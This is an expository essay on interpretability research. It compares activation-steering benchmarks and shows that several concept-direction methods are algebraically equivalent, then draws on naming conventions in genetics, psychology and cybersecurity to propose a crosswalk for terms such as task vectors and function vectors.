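By May 2026, two steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduced FLAS, which moves an activation in several small steps, each depending on the concept and the activation's current value. In held-out tests, it scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting in Wu's tests at layer 20. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reported that A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, also beat prompting and LoRA at layer 20 in both models.

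Both methods let the shift vary with the activation, as fine-tuning does, instead of adding a fixed vector. The best "activation steering" score is therefore no longer evidence about steering vectors.

AxBench tests for damage only by checking relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a broader suite, SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on 15 measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The paper also groups the methods by mechanism into those that calculate a direction from activations, those that train an intervention for each concept, and those that use one trained network to produce interventions for many concepts. The baselines are prompting and fine-tuning, and the control is a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels of the training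 texts.

Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. This doesn't make prompting better in every case. A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than prompting but did more damage, and a user who needed the stronger effect might accept that. The overall damage score also gives equal weight to 11 quite different measures, so a user who cared mainly about mathematics could rank the methods differently.

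The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns give changes on the 0-to-2 scales for instructions in English, and the last gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
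| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

FLAS and A-PSR looked similar on AxBench but behaved very differently in other languages. The suite's fixed conditions can favor some methods, though. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer intervention at layer 20, partly because FLAS and two other methods had been trained there, so a method that works best at another layer would be at a disadvantage.

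### One interface, and one vector with three names

Comparisons like these are much easier when one program can run every method. Earlier steering libraries often covered only one type of method. Repeng calculates vectors from activations, while pyreft trains interventions. Xu and colleagues' EasySteer library treats both kinds of method as functions that take an activation and return a changed one, and researchers can add new methods as plug-ins. The layer, token positions and strength are separate settings, so a researcher can hold them constant while changing the vector. Experiments on task vectors and function vectors have often failed to hold them constant. When steering at every layer on long texts, EasySteer also generated about 7,070 tokens per second, compared with about 650 for pyreft and 320 for repeng.

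A common interface can also reveal that methods with different names are the same. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of finding a concept's direction in image models. Three of them, the difference in means, FastCAV and PatCAV, got the same scores on every measure. Their vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99, so the researchers examined the formulas.

Let $\mu_+$ be the mean activation on images with the concept, $\mu_-$ the mean on images without it, and $p$ the share of images with it. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the images from $\mu_+$:

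$$\mu_+ - \left(p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-\right) = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

PatCAV divides the covariance between the activation $h$ and the label $y$, which is 1 or 0, by the variance of the label:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{p(1-p)} = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

All three methods therefore give the same direction, as the benchmark suggested. Zaigrajew and colleagues prove the FastCAV case for groups of equal size, but the algebra holds for any $p$ between 0 and 1.

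Equal scores on a few measures don't show that two methods are equivalent. On photographs of faces, AurA and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, both scoring 0.83 on one detection measure and 0.49 on the other. But removing a concept with the difference in means changed accuracy on a separate classification task by 15.3 percentage points for images without the concept, while removing it with AurA changed accuracy by only 0.6 points.

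Benchmarks can also create homonyms, where one name covers different algorithms. Wu and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues both tested "linear artificial tomography", Zou's PCA method. Wu's group paired texts at random, so the concept was sometimes in the first text and sometimes in the second. Zaigrajew's group always subtracted an image without the concept from one with it. If their software then centred the differences, it removed the concept, which would explain why the method was barely better than chance on faces, at 0.56. A reader who saw only the name in the two result tables would think both groups had tested the same algorithm.

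### A tie between two mechanisms

On AxBench, using Gemma-2-2B and the layer-10 concepts, prompting scored 0.698 and LoReFT scored 0.701, a negligible difference. With the layer-20 concepts, prompting scored 0.731. Because prompting doesn't act at any particular layer, that rise came from the different list of concepts, which changed the score about ten times as much as switching from prompting to LoReFT did.

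The two methods have almost nothing in common inside the model. Prompting adds text, such as a request to mention baseball in every answer. The weights and the computation in each layer stay as they were, and attention heads carry the request from the prompt to the tokens of the answer. LoReFT adds no text. It changes activations directly at chosen positions:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

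The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors. $Rh$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along them, and LoReFT replaces it with $Wh + b$, a function of the whole activation. LoReFT learns $R$, $W$ and $b$ separately for each concept.

The harmonic mean can hide such a difference even in the outputs. An answer rated 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 1.5, as does one rated 1, 2 and 2, although the first pushes the concept too hard and the second barely includes it. SteerScope's results suggest that something like this happened on average, since LoReFT expressed concepts more strongly than prompting but lost almost four times as much relevance.

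The tie also disappears in a larger model. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075 and LoReFT 0.777. Prompting depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, which was probably better in the larger model. LoReFT learns each concept from at most 144 texts, whatever the model's size. Treating the two methods as interchangeable because they tied would have led to a bad prediction about the larger model.

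### What the rankings leave open

A benchmark becomes less useful once the leading methods score about the same. The top three detection scores on AxBench differ by only 0.004, which is not statistically significant, and even the word-counting baseline scores almost as high. CASP's organisers could set harder proteins when methods succeeded. AxBench's concepts and data are public, so developers can also try many versions of a method and report the best, as happened in metric learning.

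Researchers who dislike a benchmark can build another, and the new one may rank methods differently. The difference in means steered better than a linear classifier on AxBench. On the faces in SwordBench, removing a concept with the difference in means changed accuracy on a separate task by 15.3 points, while logistic regression, another linear classifier, changed it by only 0.35. Both results can be right, because AxBench mostly rewards adding a concept to a text, while SwordBench measures the damage from removing one from an image. But someone who reads only one of the two will get the wrong idea about which direction is better in general.

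Besides AxBench, Yang and colleagues list four recent benchmarks for steering language models. SteeringSafety covers nine aspects of safety, FaithSteer-BENCH tests reliability at a single setting, SteerEval varies how specific the target behaviour is, and CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages. Researchers can now choose a benchmark on which their method does well, and papers that use different benchmarks are again hard to compare.

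The main benchmarks still omit the vectors that Brumley and colleagues compared in 2024. Neither AxBench nor SteerScope tests task vectors, function vectors or in-context vectors. MIB uses prompts without worked examples because its designers found it hard to separate in-context learning from the task itself. The evidence on whether these vectors are the same thing therefore comes from separate experiments, each with its own models, prompts and layers.

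## Shared names and ontologies in other fields and in interpretability

Benchmarks compare methods but don't settle what to call them. Other sciences have tried to standardize names through committees, maintained vocabularies and translation tables, with very different results. Human genetics has probably been the most successful, and one of its early cases looks much like the simultaneous introduction of task vectors and function vectors.

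### Genes with several names

In 1997 three laboratories independently discovered the same tumour-suppressor gene, according to *Cancer resistance via the downregulation of the tumor suppressors RKIP and PTEN*. One group named it PTEN, after the proteins its product resembles and its location on chromosome 10. Another named it MMAC1, for "mutated in multiple advanced cancers", according to *PTEN Gene*. The third name was TEP1. Papers kept using several of these names for a while. *Phenotypic effects of overexpression of the MMAC1 gene in prostate epithelial cells* lists TEP1 and PTEN as other names for MMAC1, and another paper is titled *Mutation in the PTEN/MMAC1 gene*.

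Different groups had named the gene after what they noticed about it, but anyone could compare the DNA sequences and see that the names referred to one gene. PTEN became the official symbol. TEP1 is now the official symbol of an unrelated gene, whose product is associated with the enzyme telomerase, so a search for TEP1 can turn up papers on either gene.

Geneticists named the same gene twice, as FANCD1 and BRCA2, before they realised it was one gene. They sort patients with Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease, into groups by which gene is defective, and FANCD1 was their name for the gene behind group D1. BRCA2 was already famous for its link to breast cancer. In 2002, Howlett and colleagues found that patients in group D1 had harmful variants in both copies of BRCA2. Prepelita and Tischkowitz (2024) call this result a landmark in *A practice changing paper*.

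Joining the names FANCD1 and BRCA2 also connected medical knowledge about Fanconi anemia and cancer. *Update of the human and mouse Fanconi anemia genes* explains that relatives with one faulty copy of the gene have a higher risk of early breast and ovarian cancer, and that the two diseases share defects in DNA repair. The official symbol is BRCA2 because that name was well established, and FANCD1 remains as an alias.

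### How the naming committee works

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) approves the names of human genes, and had approved more than 43,000 symbols by 2023, according to *Genenames.org*. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) explains that each gene has a short symbol, a longer descriptive name and an identifier tied to its sequence. The identifier changes only if the gene's definition changes substantially, for instance when researchers discover that two supposed genes are one. The committee can therefore correct a misleading name without losing track of the gene. It also lists earlier and unofficial names so that readers can still find old papers.

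Researchers can propose a symbol for a new gene, but it must be unique. According to *A guide to naming human non‐coding RNA genes*, they should check with the gene naming committee before publishing so that it can reserve the symbol. Some don't, and the gene that one group published as PANDA is officially PANDAR, while THOR is officially THORLNC.

The committee can't force anyone to use its names. According to *Towards an official gene nomenclature for Populus trichocarpa*, it urges journals not to publish new symbols without its approval. The committee's main advantage is that the large databases display the approved symbols, so researchers who look up a gene see its official name even if their own papers use a different one.

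Sometimes the committee changes a symbol to match common usage. From 2001 to 2009 the official symbol for one gene was FRAP1, but nearly everyone wrote "mTOR", short for "mammalian target of rapamycin" (rapamycin is a drug). "Mammalian" made no sense for the same gene in chickens or zebrafish. The human and mouse committees contacted 115 researchers, and most agreed on MTOR, with the M now standing for "mechanistic". The committee has also renamed 27 genes, including MARCH1 (now MARCHF1), because Microsoft Excel converted their symbols into dates.

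The committee's funding has become precarious, and Bruford and colleagues warn that if it were lost, rival official names would cause chaos. They belong to the committee, so the warning is partly an appeal for money, but the committee's work clearly depends on people who answer queries and settle disputes year after year.

### Recording what genes do

A gene's official symbol doesn't necessarily indicate its function. The Gene Ontology describes gene function using defined terms and relations between them. The terms cover molecular activities, locations in the cell and larger biological processes. For example, *DNA-binding transcription factor activity* is a subtype of *transcription regulator activity*. An annotation links a gene's product to a term and gives the evidence for the link.

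Short codes show what kind of evidence supports each annotation. *PANGEA*, which describes a tool for analysing sets of genes, gives two examples: IDA means that a direct assay supports the annotation, and ISS means that someone inferred it from sequence or structural similarity. Users who distrust such inferences can exclude them. Because the codes record the evidence separately, the same term can be used in a strong claim about one gene and a weak claim about another.

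Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, count 39,906 terms and about 1.1 million annotations with experimental support, drawn from over 185,000 publications. Trained curators read the papers and choose the terms, so authors don't have to use the ontology's vocabulary themselves. The ontology is also useful to biologists because it lets them test whether, for example, 200 genes whose activity changed in an experiment share a function more often than chance would predict.

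Over three years the consortium added 768 terms to the vocabulary and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total. Some of the retired terms described the outcome of disturbing a gene, such as *negative regulation of necrotic cell death*. If cells die more often when a gene is missing, preventing cell death is not necessarily the gene's normal function. Interpretability researchers take a similar risk when they name a vector after the effect of adding it. The "Kantian" and "utilitarian" steering vectors, for example, were nearly interchangeable.

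Revising an ontology takes a lot of work. When the consortium retired a group of terms about proteins that bind to histones, which package DNA, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations. The consortium now retires terms and points to replacements instead of merging them. Users have to cite the release they used, because a later release can change the results of an analysis.

Even a well-maintained ontology can reflect biases in the research it records. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* examined annotations from 2013 to 2022 and found consistently strong biases in which proteins they cover. A protein may have few annotations only because few people have studied it.

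### Grit, mental processes and diagnoses

Psychologists have good tools for finding duplicate names but little power to retire them. *Much Ado About Grit* (Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, 2017) combined 88 samples with about 67,000 people in total. Grit, defined as perseverance and lasting interest in long-term goals, had a correlation of 0.84 with conscientiousness after correction for measurement error, which means the two measures share about 71% of their variance. This is strong evidence of overlap, but unlike a DNA sequence, it doesn't settle whether there is one trait or two. Psychologists still have to decide how much overlap makes two traits the same, and researchers continue to study grit under its own name.

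Language models can make the search for duplicates faster. Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata (2025) built the system described earlier that compares the wording of questionnaires with their labels. It turns items, scales and labels into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning. Similarities between these embeddings helped predict how people's answers would correlate, and Wulff and Mata used them to propose a smaller set of labels. Psychologists may not adopt this set, since no committee can tell them which labels to drop.

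In cognitive science, Russell Poldrack and colleagues introduced the Cognitive Atlas in 2011, an online ontology that defines mental processes and experimental tasks and records which tasks researchers use to measure which processes. A standard format for brain-imaging data has a recommended but optional field for the Atlas's task identifiers. Agreeing on a task is easier than agreeing on a process. For example, two laboratories can follow the same instructions for a memory test while disagreeing about what "working memory" is.

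The Research Domain Criteria had more funding. The US National Institute of Mental Health began the project around 2009 to organise research by dimensions such as responses to threat or reward, instead of by diagnoses such as depression. In 2013 the institute's director, Thomas Insel, announced that it would move its research funding away from the standard diagnostic categories. This gave researchers who wanted grants a reason to learn the new terms, but doctors and insurers had no such reason and still use the established diagnoses. The institute never intended the criteria as a replacement diagnostic manual, so this is not exactly a failure, but it shows that a funder's influence over vocabulary may not extend beyond the researchers who seek its grants.

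### Two companies' names for the same attackers

Computer-security companies name the groups they believe are behind cyberattacks. Microsoft calls one Russian group Midnight Blizzard, CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear, and others call it APT29. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced a shared crosswalk, a table that maps one company's names onto the other's. Their analysts had already matched more than 80 groups, confirming, for instance, that Microsoft's Volt Typhoon and CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda were the same Chinese group. Both companies kept their own names and said they were not trying to create a single standard.

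There were good reasons to keep both sets of names. Each company sees attacks on its own customers and infers which ones have a common source, so one company's group can correspond to parts of two groups in the other's records. Using a single name for these groups would hide that disagreement. A crosswalk can also hide it if every row equates two names, so it needs a way to record partial overlap.

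### What made shared names work

One explanation for these differences is that shared names need a fixed object to refer to, a body with the authority to set them, and journals or databases that require them.

| Names for | What they refer to | Who decides | Where the names have force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genes | A DNA sequence | One committee | Major databases display them | Wide use, with old names as aliases |
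| Gene functions | A written definition | A consortium | Curators apply them | Wide use, with frequent revision |
| Personality traits | Something inferred from answers | Nobody | Nowhere | Duplicate names persist |
| Mental processes and tasks (Cognitive Atlas) | A written definition | Contributors to the Atlas | Optional field in data files | Partial uptake |
| Dimensions of mental health (Research Domain Criteria) | A written definition | A funding agency | Its grant programmes | Use in research, little in clinics |
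| Attackers | A group inferred from intrusions | Each company | Its own products | Both sets of names, plus a crosswalk |

Human genes fit the explanation well, although the requirement is weaker than it sounds because the committee can only encourage journals to comply. The Gene Ontology fits less well because its terms don't refer to a fixed object like a DNA sequence, and authors don't have to use them. It works because curators translate authors' wording into its terms and biologists get a useful analysis from it.

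The fixed object also has to be what the name refers to. A questionnaire is a fixed text that two psychologists can compare word for word, but "grit" refers to a trait, which they have to infer. Security analysts likewise have logs of an intrusion but have to infer who was behind it. A fixed object mainly makes it easy to settle whether two names are synonyms. Whether people then use one name depends more on who maintains it and what they gain by using it. Six hand-picked cases can't prove this, especially as the fields differ in many other ways, but they give some idea of what interpretability would need.

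### What a name could refer to in a language model

Open models give interpretability researchers an unusually good fixed object to refer to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly, and can reproduce its computations and intervene on them very precisely. A record of the model version, prompts, layer and formula would identify a vector almost as reliably as a sequence identifies a gene.

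Most names for vectors refer to something else, though, such as a task or behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers must posit the variables a model uses in its computation, as physicists posited subatomic particles. Knowing every weight doesn't reveal which variables those are.

Even in one model, a behaviour may not pick out a single vector. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to the activation at some layer. To first order, adding $v$ changes the output by $Jv$. If another vector $n$ has no effect, so that $Jn=0$, then

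$$J(v+n) = Jv + Jn = Jv.$$

Suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$ then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is 0.32. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of argument to conclude that infinitely many directions can steer a model equivalently. The paper reports that this problem persisted across models, traits and sets of prompts, even though a direction that has no effect on one prompt could matter on another.

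In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the model had to treat a codename as a known city or function. The obvious steering vector is the average activation for the real city or function minus the activation for its codename, and it worked well in early layers. The steering vector that the researchers trained usually pointed in a very different direction, so "the London vector" could refer to either one.

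Comparing different models is harder still. A vector from GPT-J has 4,096 numbers and one from Llama 2 70B has 8,192, so nobody can compare them entry by entry. Even two models of the same size have no common axes if they were trained separately.

Geneticists have a similar problem when naming genes across species, but they can use common descent. A human gene and a mouse gene can share a name because they descend from the same ancestral gene. Curators also use descent to infer what genes do. Annotations inferred this way covered 82% of human protein-coding genes, compared with 68% for experimental evidence alone. Fine-tuned copies of a language model also have a common ancestor, so a vector might reasonably keep its name across them. For separately trained models, which have no common ancestor, a shared name has to be based on what the vectors do, which makes it more like a Gene Ontology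 term than a gene symbol.

### Proposals for common definitions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have tried to settle the meaning of interpretability's basic terms, but they disagree. "Feature" is the clearest example. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction in its activations, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. They recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal part and "content" for what it represents.

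*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace of a model's representations, whether or not it means anything to a person. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that a feature is a component with a specific causal role in the researcher's simplified causal model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define features as the relevant variables in the network's own computation.

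Whether a direction that makes a model refuse requests counts as a feature depends on the definition. Joshi and colleagues would call it a feature however it works. Under Lan and colleagues' definition, the feature would be a refusal variable in someone's hypothesis, and the direction might implement that variable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition would exclude the direction if the model did not normally use it to decide whether to refuse.

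"Faithfulness" has the same problem. Lan and colleagues use it for how closely a simplified causal model matches the network's behaviour under interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast "explanatory faithfulness", which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations, with merely producing the same outputs. The MIB benchmark already had two different scores to cover what researchers meant by the word.

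Other papers define terms only for their own use. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses "steering vector" for the whole intervention, "steering direction" for the vector itself and "steering factor" for the multiplier. These definitions are clear within the paper, but most researchers use "steering vector" for the vector itself, so the field has another term with two meanings.

Researchers have also defined the name of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be about the model, refer to real entities inside it, describe causal mechanisms and be falsifiable. Sharkey and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise beyond their training data. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, looks at the wider field and finds three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability: that interpretability implies explainability,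 that explainability implies interpretability, and that the two words mean the same thing. Zhong proposes that interpretability concerns how well an observer can understand something, while explainability concerns the ability to construct and communicate an account of it. Zhong presents these as working definitions, and they don't provide a way to measure either property.

### Saying how strong the evidence is

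Researchers may find it easier to agree on evidence than on what a feature is. Joshi and colleagues classify claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. A claim on the lowest rung might be that an activation predicts refusal. A claim on the second might be that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. A claim on the third might be that a given change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

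Steering experiments provide evidence on the middle rung. They can show that a vector controls how honest a model's answers are, but showing that the model uses an "honesty variable" in its own computation would need further evidence, such as the vector working on different kinds of text and affecting honesty specifically.

Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the 185 claims the model could score, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method supported. This fell to 47% when they excluded cases that depended only on conventional phrases or the word "the", as in "the circuit".

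These figures measure ambiguous wording more than exaggerated results. The scoring rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but many researchers use the word to mean only that a classifier can read the information from the activations. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the figures to dismiss the findings. Still, a word used for a causal claim in one paper and a correlation in another is a homonym, and it misleads readers about the strength of a result.

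Some authors have started to tie their terms to tests. The glossary in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a paper on attention heads, defines terms by what a test supports and makes no general claim about transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers and calls on researchers to state the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on.

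Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade whole methods instead of single claims. Their five tiers run from basic accuracy and relevance to predictions that new experiments confirm. The middle tier covers stable results and clear language. They point out that "bias" means systematic error to a statistician and may mean discrimination to a regulator. Their model example is the iterative random forest, a method for finding interactions among variables such as genes. It does well on the tiers, but Yu helped to develop it and it inspired the framework, so it is a weak test of the framework even though it illustrates it well.

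Software may provide interpretability's closest equivalent to the Gene Ontology's curated records. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a database of about 13,000 studies, classified by object of study, method and intended application. Three people checked 100 random records and found an accuracy of at least 90%. Authors don't have to change their vocabulary, which avoids the hardest part of standardisation. But classifying two papers under the same method doesn't establish that their vectors are interchangeable. If the error rate is near 10%, more than a thousand records could also contain mistakes.

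### Is it too early for standards?

Lan and colleagues begin their case for common standards with a dispute about how small networks learn group operations, such as combining two rotations. Two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory explanations. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. Shared definitions might have exposed the mismatch sooner, but the third study would still have been needed to work out what the networks were doing.

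Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would discuss replications and criticisms, and gradually turn good practice into guidelines. They also want a standard format for reporting experiments. One of their precedents is MIAME, a 2001 list of the minimum information that biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Researchers can follow a list like that without sharing a theory. A survey by Barez and colleagues also cites calls for such a platform, but Fazl Barez co-wrote the proposal too, so the survey is not independent support.

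One objection to shared standards is that a young field may standardise the wrong categories. Lan and colleagues reply that their guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. This is a reasonable defence of reporting rules, but it works less well for definitions of what is inside a model. Early researchers often treated single neurons as the natural units of a network, then found that many respond to unrelated things. If a committee had catalogued neurons by function at the time, much of its catalogue would now be misleading. Sharkey and colleagues think that attention heads and layers are not natural units either.

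Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without deciding which is the true level, and the useful division depends on the question. Controlling a model's answers may require a different division from explaining how it generalises. If they are right, a single official list of parts would be a mistake even in a mature field.

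The Gene Ontology shows that a shared vocabulary can drop thousands of bad terms and remain usable, but also that this takes a lot of work. Interpretability has no comparable group of curators, and Lan and colleagues' platform had no users yet when they proposed it. For now, it is safer to standardise how each experiment is described and leave the names alone, as a crosswalk does.

### A crosswalk entry for task and function vectors

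Researchers already write informal crosswalks in their related-work sections. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), for example, describes function vectors, task vectors, in-context vectors and steering vectors in one sentence each. A proper entry would put the same information into fixed fields so readers could see where two methods differ. The entry below covers antonyms in GPT-J, which both original papers tested.

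| Field | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Antonym pairs joined by arrows, then a dummy query | Ten antonym pairs in a question-and-answer template; shuffled answers to choose the heads |
| Component | Whole residual stream at the last arrow, one intermediate layer | Mean outputs of 10 attention heads at the last token, added together |
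| Operation | Replaces the state at the same layer in a prompt without examples | Added to the state at layer 9 in a prompt without examples |
| Evidence | Intervention: accuracy rose from 43% to 68% | Intervention: 48% accuracy on queries the model could answer with ten examples |
| Other uses of the name | A difference between weights (Ilharco and colleagues); an average state that is added (Kharlapenko and colleagues) | Either kind of vector (Yanaka and Yamamoto); a difference in means (Nadaf) |
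| Relation in this model | Not tested under matched conditions | Not tested under matched conditions |
| Relation in general | Overlaps with function vector | Overlaps with task vector |

The last two rows differ because the best evidence that these vectors overlap comes from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A single row marked "overlapping" would have suggested that someone had established the overlap for GPT-J.

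The separate fields also show that 68% and 48% cannot be fairly compared. If someone ran a matched experiment, the result would replace "not tested" in the entry, and neither paper would have to change its terms.

The prompts field needs to record the format as well as the task, because Opiełka and colleagues got very different function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. An antonym vector from multiple-choice questions would need its own entry, linked to this one as "same heads and concept, different format". Each entry would also need a permanent identifier and a date, so a paper could cite the version it relied on and later readers could see whether the stated relation had changed.
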